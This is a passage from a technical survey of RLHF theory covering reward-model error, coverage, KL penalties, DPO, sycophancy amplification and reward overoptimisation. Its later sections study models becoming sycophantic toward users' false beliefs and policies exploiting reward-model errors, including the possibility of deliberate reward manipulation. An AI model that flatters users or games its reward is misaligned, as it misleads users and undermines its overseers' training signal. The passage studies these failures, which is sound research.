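The derivation is short, and it shows where each assumption is needed. Fix a prompt, let e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) be the error of the learned reward, and let J(π) be the average latent reward of a policy. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy that maximises the learned reward. Replacing r* with r̂ − e gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ E_π*(r̂) − E_π̂(r̂) ] + E_π̂(e) − E_π*(e),

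where E_π is the average over responses from π. The square bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises r̂. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂(e) − E_π*(e).

The loss is at most the amount by which r̂ overestimates the reward of the learned policy's responses, minus the amount by which it overestimates the reward of the best policy's responses. An error that is the same for all responses therefore cancels.

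The data limit this difference only if they contain similar pairs. Draw y from π̂ and y' from π*. The right-hand side is the average of e(y) − e(y'), which can't exceed its root mean square. Now suppose that no pair is more than C times as likely in this draw as in the comparison distribution μ. The mean square is then at most C times its value on the data, and

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C · ε, where ε² = E_μ[ (e(y) − e(y'))² ].

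This argument requires the data to cover π̂, but nobody knows π̂ when collecting the data. Training also steers π̂ towards responses that r̂ overrates, which are often ones that raters seldom saw.

### Pessimism

Zhan and colleagues therefore keep every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best fit, instead of training on a single fitted one. They score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these functions and choose the policy with the highest score. Because comparisons show only differences in reward, each score is relative to a reference distribution of responses, such as those in the dataset.

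If r* is among the rewards kept, the chosen policy's true value is at least its score. That score is at least as high as the target's, because the method chooses the policy with the highest score. The loss is then at most the gap between the target's true value and its score, which depends only on how well the data determine the rewards of the target's responses. The data no longer need to cover the learned policy. Zhan and colleagues also point out that the bound is zero when the dataset's own responses serve as both target and reference, so the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the data, with high probability.

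Without pessimism, a single comparison can lead the policy to choose the worst response. Suppose the latent rewards of A, B and C are 0.4, 0 and −1. Raters compare A with B many times but compare C only once, with B. C wins that comparison with probability 27%. When it does, the fit gives C the highest reward allowed, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward always writes C, whose latent reward is 1.4 lower than A's. More comparisons of A with B don't help. With pessimism, the policy writes A, because C could win once even if its reward is low.

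Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can persist by constructing a problem with four responses. The policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Thin coverage causes the persistent loss, since the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model can express r*.

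Good coverage is especially hard to achieve for long texts. Zhan and colleagues show that if a target policy is up to C times as likely as the data to take each step, it can be C^H times as likely to produce a sequence of H steps. A ratio of 1.1 per token can become almost 14,000 over 100 tokens. They also prove that good coverage of individual steps isn't enough to guarantee learning from comparisons of whole sequences, even if the latent reward is a sum over steps. These are worst cases, and C can be far smaller when the reward model has a simple structure.

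An earlier paper, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies failures that occur when a reward learned alongside one policy is used to train another from a random start. Something similar to thin coverage may explain these failures, since the new policy presumably tries behaviour that the first policy had already abandoned when the comparisons were made.

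### What the KL penalty changes

Pessimism is hard to implement. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their final step is computationally hard in general. Zhu and colleagues say that their method may not be directly usable with a neural network, but they suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

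Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make this precise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution of the penalised problem satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^(1/β).

The KL penalty limits how much more likely a response can be under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Comparisons drawn from the reference policy therefore cover every policy that training could choose. Wu and colleagues, who write η for 1/β, show that one can then use the fitted reward directly, without pessimism. The failure that Zhu and colleagues found concerns a policy trained without the penalty, so the two results are consistent. The guarantee weakens as the penalty does, because the limit on the ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with 1/β.

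The penalty also reduces the amount of data needed. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the number of comparisons needed for a small loss ε grows like 1/ε with the penalty, instead of 1/ε² without it. The reason lies in the rearranged RLHF objective, β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β). In terms of that objective, a policy trained on the wrong reward loses exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ π_β), where π_β is now the best penalised policy under r*. For small reward errors this is about

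Var(e) / (2β),

where the variance is over responses from the policy. The loss thus depends on the square of the reward error. Halving the error needs four times as much data, but it also cuts the loss to a quarter.

These faster rates are for the loss relative to the best *penalised* policy, which can fall short of the best policy by up to β KL(π* ‖ π_ref). If the best response to a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, this divergence is 13.8. The limit on the shortfall is then 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is uninformative because rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. At β = 0.01 it is still 0.14. A developer can't make both sources of error small by adjusting β alone.

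Both papers assume that the model class contains the true model. The penalty limits how far a policy can go to exploit an error in the reward, but it doesn't correct the error.

### The error that more data doesn't remove

The data error ε has two parts. Let r† be the reward that the model would learn from unlimited comparisons, i.e. the closest one to the oracle in the sense of the logistic loss. By the triangle inequality,

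ε ≤ ε_sampling + ε_misfit,

where ε_sampling is the root-mean-square gap between r̂ and r† on the compared pairs, and ε_misfit is the gap between r† and r*. For well-behaved models, the sampling part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The misfit part doesn't depend on n. It is zero if the model can express r* and uses the right link.

Suppose coverage is 100 and the root-mean-square misfit is 0.05. Up to constants, the bound on the loss then never falls below √100 × 0.05 = 0.5. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is half the range, even though the reward model would look excellent on held-out comparisons. Collecting new comparisons of responses like those the policy now writes could reduce coverage to 4, which would lower the bound's minimum to 0.1 if the misfit stayed the same. But the misfit could change, because r† depends on which pairs raters compare.

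Pessimism does not protect against misfit. As n grows, the set of plausible rewards shrinks around r† and eventually excludes the true reward r*. Even the least favourable reward in the set may then assign a policy a higher value than r* does, and more data narrows the set further without correcting this error.

A floor in an upper bound doesn't prove that the policy loses anything. The inequality limits the loss to at most 0.5, and the actual loss might be zero. The errors may cancel between the two policies, or they may affect only responses that neither policy produces. Even a large error has no effect on a policy that maximises r̂ if the best response still has the highest score. Whether misfit does harm depends on what kind it is.

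### When the reward model is too simple

Suppose that r* exists and the link is logistic, but the reward model can't express r*. The loss can then be real and large. Take a reward model that scores responses only by length, with one adjustable weight, and consider three responses:

| Response | Length | Latent reward | Close linear reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
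| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The linear reward 0.5 − 0.5 × length is within 0.02 of the truth for every response. But suppose raters compare only A with B. A is slightly longer and slightly better, so the fitted reward gives length a weight of +0.5. It reproduces the comparisons perfectly but ranks C highest. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore produces C and loses 0.51 in true reward, even with unlimited data.

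If the latent reward were linear in length, comparing A with B often enough would reveal the weight on length, and so the reward of C. This is why the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues can be finite for responses that raters never see, as long as the responses' features vary in the same directions as those in the data. This extrapolation relies on realisability. Without realisability, a developer needs comparisons that include those responses, or ones so similar that the reward model's misfit is nearly the same for both.

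### When the link function is wrong

The reward model may be flexible enough and still assume the wrong link function. For example, raters might follow the Bradley-Terry formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. If two responses differ by 3 in latent reward, the better one wins 90.7% of comparisons. Fitting the plain Bradley-Terry model to this pair gives a reward difference of 2.28, which is 0.72 too low.

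That error raises the floor in the bound, but the policy that maximises the reward still picks the right response. The same holds for more than two responses under the conditions of the Borda theorem. If D is the distribution that the compared responses come from, the Borda score of y is

Σ D(z) F( r*(y) − r*(z) ),

which increases with r*(y) for any increasing link F. The fitted reward therefore has the same order as r*.

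The reward differences are still the wrong size, which matters under a KL penalty. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the trained policy would favour the better one by about 10 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. A developer who tunes β by checking samples may correct for this without knowing it. If responses share parameters or come from different sources, their order can change too.

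### When there is no latent reward

If no r* generates the oracle, J(π) is undefined, and so is the regret against r*, J(π*) − J(π̂). One can still calculate a policy's shortfall under r†, the reward model's limit, but a small shortfall means only that the policy scores well under r†.

A meaningful guarantee then has to be about win rates against a specified opponent, because which policy is better can depend on the opponent. In the earlier example with a divisive response A, a solid response B and a weak response C, always writing B has a higher win rate than always writing A against a random draw from the three. But when the two policies face each other, always writing A wins.

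The Borda theorem guarantees that, for any oracle, a policy trained under the theorem's conditions and without a KL penalty has the highest possible win rate against the source of the data. The policy can still lose to a particular opponent, as B does to A.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound for a general oracle on how a policy performs against its worst opponent in a game with a KL penalty. Their theorem doesn't require r*, but it assumes that the class of pairwise models contains the true oracle. Without the latent reward, the realisability assumption therefore applies to a larger class of models, where it is easier to satisfy.

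### Why the bounds grow exponentially with the reward range

The factor κ in the guarantee can be enormous. Comparisons reveal probabilities, and a developer has to convert them into reward differences. Near a difference z, a small error in the probability becomes an error in the reward that is larger by a factor of 1/σ'(z), where

σ'(z) = 1 / (2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

For large z this factor is about e^z. It is 4 at z = 0, 150 at z = 5 and 22,000 at z = 10. The table shows roughly how many comparisons of a single pair it takes to tell a reward gap from one that is larger by 1, if the two win rates must differ by twice the standard error of the observed rate.

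| Reward gaps to tell apart | Win rates | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | about 20 |
| 5 and 6 | 99.33% and 99.75% | about 1,000 |
| 10 and 11 | 99.9955% and 99.9983% | about 150,000 |

The worst-case bounds are even larger, since the number of comparisons in the theorem of Zhan and colleagues grows with κ², or about e^(2R). Ordinary questions can also produce large reward gaps. If a question has one correct answer that raters nearly always recognise, the Bradley-Terry model can represent their choices only by giving that answer a much higher reward than the others.

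Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential factor is avoidable if the developer can collect new comparisons during training. They argue that the factor arises when one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the much weaker reference policy. The current policy then nearly always wins, so the labels give little information about which of its responses are best.

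Their method compares the current policy with a fixed opponent for a while, and trains it to raise its win rate. The improved policy then becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats about R times. The proof rests on an inequality for a single prompt. Let y° be the best response, y the policy's response and y' the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y' in reward, then

r*(y°) − r*(y) ≤ 20 R [ P(y° ≻ y') − P(y ≻ y') ].

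When the opponent is good enough, a shortfall in win rate translates into a shortfall in reward by a factor proportional to R instead of e^R. A high win rate against a poor opponent still guarantees a fixed improvement in reward, so repeated rounds eventually produce a good opponent.

The number of comparisons now grows like R⁷/ε². Ignoring constants, R⁷ drops below e^(2R) once R exceeds about 6.6, so the improvement is mainly of theoretical interest for moderate R. The theorem still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a class that contains r*.

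Chen and colleagues found signs of the underlying problem in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in three rounds of DPO. When one response in each pair came from the original model, the trained model's win rate over that model reached 89%, but the distribution of its rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. When both responses came from the latest model, the rewards kept improving. A preference model both labeled the pairs and graded the results, so the experiment tests how informative the comparisons are, not whether the reward matches what people want.

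### Small errors in the model of the rater

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The paper studies demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner infers the parameters θ of a person's reward from the person's actions, using an assumed model of how people act.

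With continuous actions, for any dataset and any assumed model of a person's behaviour, there is a true pattern of behaviour arbitrarily close to the model that still makes the inferred parameters badly wrong. Their squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters. This doesn't require an unlikely dataset, since the data consist of the person's most likely actions.

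In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person behaves exactly as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more likely than predicted to choose an action in a tiny interval around one value. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the recorded action is that value, it is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, which a learner with the standard model will miss.

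This construction is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because it places the deviation exactly on the observed data. They also give a condition that rules it out. The log-probability of every action, under both the true and the assumed behaviour, must curve downwards as a function of θ, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. (The technical term is strong log-concavity.) An action that has become less likely as a parameter rises then can't become more likely again as it rises further. Under this condition,

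E[ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour),

where θ̂ are the inferred parameters, θ* are the parameters that the correct model would give, and the divergence is an average over the situations that the person encounters.

Some simple navigation problems violate the condition. But when Hong and colleagues ran experiments with grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small errors in the human model didn't cause large errors in the reward. The same held when they built the true behaviour from demonstrations by ten people. However, they measured the error in the reward's parameters, not how much worse a policy trained on that reward would perform.

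Their theorem doesn't directly cover comparisons, but the constant c has a natural counterpart. For a linear reward and the logistic loss, the curvature from one comparison along a single feature is σ'(z) times the squared difference in that feature, where z is the reward gap. This curvature is small when reward gaps are large or when the compared responses hardly differ, the same two conditions that make κ and C large.

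The length example has very little curvature. A and B differ by 0.02 in length, so c = ¼ × 0.02² = 0.0001, and the factor 2/c is 20,000. The close linear reward predicts that raters prefer A to B 49.75% of the time, while the true rate is 50.25%. That error of half a percentage point is enough to change the weight on length from −0.5 to +0.5. So a small error can still do great damage if the comparisons carry little information about a feature that the policy can change a lot, even though the logistic loss rules out the spikes in Hong and colleagues' construction.

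### Does DPO avoid the problem?

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with learning a separate reward model, for rewards that are linear in fixed features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation. Although DPO has no separate reward model, the comparison still assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

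When the reward model can express r*, the bound for RLHF contains a term proportional to √(d_R/n), and the bound for DPO contains one proportional to d_P/(βn), where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. Both bounds also include a term for the KL penalty. DPO needs a moderate β to balance its two terms, and with the best choice of β its bound is proportional to √(d_P/n). RLHF then has the advantage if the reward has fewer features than the policy.

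When the reward model can't express r* but some linear reward is within ε_app of it everywhere, the RLHF bound gains a constant, 2ε_app. For DPO the extra term is the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of

β KL(π_θ* ‖ π_β),

where π_θ* is the best penalised policy that the policy class can express and π_β is the best of all. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can make this term vanish as data accumulate, by letting β shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

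The constant 2 on ε_app for RLHF looks too small, because it includes no coverage factor. In the length example, some linear reward is within 0.02 of the true reward everywhere, so 2ε_app is at most 0.04, but the policy loses 0.51. Fitting selects the linear reward that is closest to the truth on the compared pairs, and that reward may not be close elsewhere.

The conclusion about DPO also assumes, as Nika and colleagues state, that the divergence stays bounded as β shrinks. By the identity for the RLHF objective, β times this divergence is exactly what the best available policy loses under the penalised objective. The assumption can fail because lowering β doesn't expand a limited policy class. Suppose that two responses differ by 1 in reward and that no policy in the class can favour the better one by more than 10 to 1. As β falls, the ideal policy becomes nearly certain to choose the better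 response, and the divergence grows like 1/β. The loss then approaches 1/11, the reward lost by writing the worse response one time in eleven.

Nika and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the policy class contains π_β. They assume it does at the start of their analysis, which makes the extra term zero, but later describe π_θ* as only the best fit to π_β. If the class contains π_β, DPO has the smaller bound because its model is flexible enough and the reward model isn't. Both results are upper bounds, so this doesn't show that DPO loses less.

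Misfit therefore limits RLHF through the rewards its reward model can express, and DPO through the policies its language model can express. Developers often build the reward model from the same language model they later train, so there is no general reason to expect one limit to be much tighter than the other.

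## How optimisation enlarges the mismatch

The closed-form policy puts the learned reward through an exponential, so a small error in the reward can become a large error in the policy. The odds between two responses to a prompt are

π(y | x) / π(y' | x) = [ π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y' | x) ] · exp( (r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y')) / β ).

If the reward gap is wrong by ε, the odds are wrong by a factor of exp(ε/β). In the earlier example with a divisive response A and a solid response B, the fit with equal sampling scored B higher by 0.44, although 55% of raters prefer A. An error of 0.44 changes the odds by a factor of 1.6 if β = 1, and by a factor of about 80 if β = 0.1. (Measured against the oracle's own log-odds, which favour A by 0.20, the error is 0.64, and the factor at β = 0.1 is about 600.)

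Training magnifies correct reward gaps in the same way. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward is exact, the exponential raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy writes A and B equally often, a 55% preference for A produces a policy that writes A 88% of the time.

### Order and size

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. The reference policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, so the earlier rewards of 3, 2 and 1 select the same responses as 300, 2 and 1. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the rewards. If β = 1 and the reference policy writes the three responses equally often, the trained policy writes the best one 67% of the time with the first set of rewards and practically always with the second. Tuning β can undo a change that multiplies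 all the gaps between rewards by the same factor, but not one that stretches some gaps more than others.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to preserve the order of the true rewards, because any increasing transformation of the reward has the same best response. They replace the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier that reads each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, using existing reward models in place of raters. The classifier generally selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry model, though Bradley-Terry was better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With unlimited data and independently drawn pairs, both methods would rank responses by Borda score, so the difference presumably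 comes from how they handle limited and noisy data.

These experiments used best-of-N selection to evaluate every reward model, with N = 500 in the main comparison, so they can't show whether the sizes of the rewards matter. Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees with the labels will mostly agree with the true order, but the proof applies only when the model agrees with at least 85% of the labels. In their worked example, raters label only about 67.5% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect model would not reach 85% agreement.

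*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when only the order of the answers is right. Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the reference policy's answers agree with it while the other half correct it. Every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% have a reward of 0, and the other 10% are excellent and have a reward of R. The order of the answers is the same for every R above 1. The table shows how often the final answer agrees with the user.

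| Method | R = 2 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% | 50% |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 52% | 40% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 62% | under 0.1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Best of 4 | 77% | 77% |
| Best of 64 | 4% | 4% |

With β = 10 or β = 1, the size of R determines whether training increases or decreases the model's agreement. Sun and colleagues' argument therefore holds for best-of-N selection but fails for training with a KL penalty.

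The table also shows that more optimisation can reverse an effect. With R = 2, agreement rises as β falls to about 0.9, then declines, dropping below its starting point once β is under 0.46. The excellent corrections, which are too rare to matter under weak optimisation, dominate under strong optimisation.

### Why training can make a model more agreeable

Shapira and colleagues use such examples to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. They start from an identity that applies to any measurable behaviour. Let g(y) measure the behaviour in a response, for example 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The trained policy reweights the reference policy by w = exp(r̂/β), so its average of g is E_ref[g w] / E_ref[w]. Subtracting the reference policy's own average gives

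E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r̂/β)) / Z.

Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, among the reference policy's responses, with the exponentiated reward. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL weight.)

If each response either agrees with a false belief or doesn't, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(r̂/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over the others. Shapira and colleagues' point that agreement hardly changes when the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs holds only if the optimisation is weak. If m₁/m₀ is 80, a policy that agreed once in a thousand answers would agree about 7% of the time after training.

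When β is large, exp(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β, and the change in agreement is approximately

p₁ p₀ (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of the others) / β,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two groups under the reference policy. Under weak optimisation, agreement thus rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. For best-of-N selection, the change is N Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. This formula contains only ranks, as one would expect.

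### How raters' bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. They define a bias statistic, B, as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in these mixed pairs, with both responses drawn from the reference policy. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, log-odds are differences in reward, so B equals the mean reward gap.

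B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 75% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only once in 100,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer the agreeing response in 67.5% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.16. Weak optimisation would make the model less agreeable, because the penalty for the absurd responses outweighs the modest rewards for the rest.

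If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the mean reward gap can have the opposite sign from B. Shapira and colleagues construct an oracle with two agreeing responses, A₁ and A₂, and two correcting ones, C₁ and C₂. The reference policy generates them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. The table lists the pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. Its last column gives the probabilities implied by their fitted rewards.

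| Pair | Share of mixed pairs | Raters prefer agreement | Log-odds | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, C₁ | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 39.7% |
| A₁, C₂ | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50.2% |
| A₂, C₁ | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47.0% |
| A₂, C₂ | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 57.6% |
| Average | | 48.4% | 0.32 | 48.4% |

Weak optimisation makes the model less agreeable, because the fitted reward is on average about 0.07 lower for agreeing responses. This is the opposite of what B predicts: its value of 0.32 implies that training will make the model more agreeable.

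The averages in the last row explain the reversal. B is positive only because raters prefer A₂ to C₂ so strongly. Minimising the logistic loss matches win rates instead of log-odds. Adding the score equations for A₁ and A₂ cancels the comparisons between them, so the fit must reproduce the overall rate at which agreement wins, which is 48.4%, slightly in favour of correction. So it isn't obvious that the fit has reversed the raters' preferences. When no reward fits exactly, the average log-odds and the average win rate can imply different preferences, and the fit matches the win rate.

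Shapira and colleagues prove that B still predicts the right sign if it is large enough compared with the misfit. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the average error in the fitted probabilities is ε, then a B above ε / (δ(1 − δ)) guarantees a positive gap. In the example δ is 0.02, so the guarantee requires B to exceed 51 times the average error.

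### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and other sources and added pressure from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 responses from a model instructed to agree with the user and 64 from a model instructed to be accurate.

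The rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The problem is the roughly 30% to 40% of prompts on which the agreeing responses had the higher average reward, a share that was similar for all three reward models.

The team next applied best-of-N selection to a separate 8-billion-parameter language model. As N grew, the model agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This matches the theory's prediction, although the theory also allows reversals at large N. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO. The PPO-trained version was an existing open-source model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the three rewards the team had measured.

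The different instructions may also have changed the style of the responses. An answer written to support the user probably sounds warmer, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for that style.

### A biased oracle or an unfaithful reward

A reward model can favour agreement for two reasons. Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may have learned this preference accurately. Or raters may always choose a correction over an agreeable falsehood, but the reward model, trained on few such pairs, has learned only that raters usually prefer friendly answers.

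Reward model error and rater bias can produce policies that look identical, but the two problems need different remedies. If the reward model predicts the raters' preferences wrongly, a more flexible model should help, as should more comparisons between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. If the raters themselves are biased, both measures make the reward reproduce the bias more exactly. The developer then has to change the raters, change their instructions, or correct the reward afterwards.

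Shapira and colleagues favour rater bias as the explanation, and describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory supports this for a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. Their experiments can't distinguish rater bias from reward model error, because they measured reward model scores, not raters' choices. All three reward models could have misjudged unfamiliar answers in similar ways. A direct test would ask people to compare the same agreeing and correcting answers, and check whether they prefer agreement as often as the reward models predict.

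Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement when the bias is real. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each response that endorses a false belief, whenever that quantity is positive. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

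### Experiments with a simulated oracle

Experiments with a simulated gold model can separate the two explanations, because the oracle is sound by definition and any harm comes from the learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

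The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d (a − b d) for best-of-N selection,

R(d) = d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The second formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) The first curve peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about seven times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

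Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score it reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If the learned reward were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as fast as the learned reward but never fall.

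New comparisons should reduce this problem. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Under these assumptions, covering the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, raises the final gold score by b d log k.

The experiment isn't evidence that human preferences lack a latent reward. The decline happened even though the gold labels came from a single score and so contained no cycles or disagreement between raters. Gao and colleagues also stress that their setup leaves out any gap between raters' labels and what people want. With human raters, that gap would add to the errors they measured.

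### What later experiments found

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach, the achievable gain grows roughly like

√( min( log M, K ) ).

In this argument, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy with a divergence of K can gain at most s√(2K), which is about the gain from picking the best of e^K draws. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of these is only about s√(2 log 2M) above average. Beyond K ≈ log M, the comparisons can't guide the policy any further. A developer with more comparisons should therefore let the policy move further, but only in proportion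 to log M.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy. As M rose 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score they could reach closely fitted √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that range. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest reward model, however, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

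Their proof uses an ideal learned reward, equal to the expected true reward given all the labels. A policy that optimises this reward gains, on average, exactly as much true reward as learned reward, so further optimisation never lowers the expected true reward. Since true reward does decline in practice, fitted rewards must differ from this ideal by overrating the responses that optimisation finds.

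A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy, either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied AI judges that compare two stories and pick the better one. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes. Smaller judges learned from its labels and then supplied the comparisons for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold labels more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained by the judges that answered at once reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge.

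With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained version of the same judge agreed with the gold labels 60% of the time, compared with 83% after training, yet the policy trained with it ended slightly higher, at 542. Raychev and colleagues note that the two types of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

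These judges gave only preferences, not scores, so overoptimisation doesn't require an explicit reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that any evaluator that compresses many human criteria into a simple signal has blind spots, and that more capable models will exploit them more. The simulated-oracle experiments don't clearly support the claim about capability. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by similar amounts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result that, under methods like DPO, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. The same paper also cites evidence from other settings that more capable agents often do exploit faulty rewards. Gao and colleagues' models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately,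 and they warned that their curves might break down for models that are.

### When a KL penalty fails

The usual defence against reward error is to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that this defence can fail completely if extreme errors are not rare enough. The failure can occur when the error has a heavy tail, which means that the probability of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−st) for every positive s.

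Suppose the learned reward has a heavy tail, so that a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability t⁻³. If we change the policy so that one response in a thousand scores above 1,000, instead of one in a billion, the average reward rises by at least about 1, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.013. With a threshold of a million and a probability of one in a million, the gain is just as large and the divergence is about 0.00003. With a light tail of e^(−t), the divergence in the same construction approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

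By slightly raising the probability of very high-scoring responses, a policy can reach any average learned reward while barely diverging from the reference policy. The penalised objective then has no maximum, whatever the value of β, and Z in the closed-form solution is infinite. If the true reward has a light tail, staying this close to the reference policy leaves the average true reward almost unchanged, so the high scores are nearly all error.

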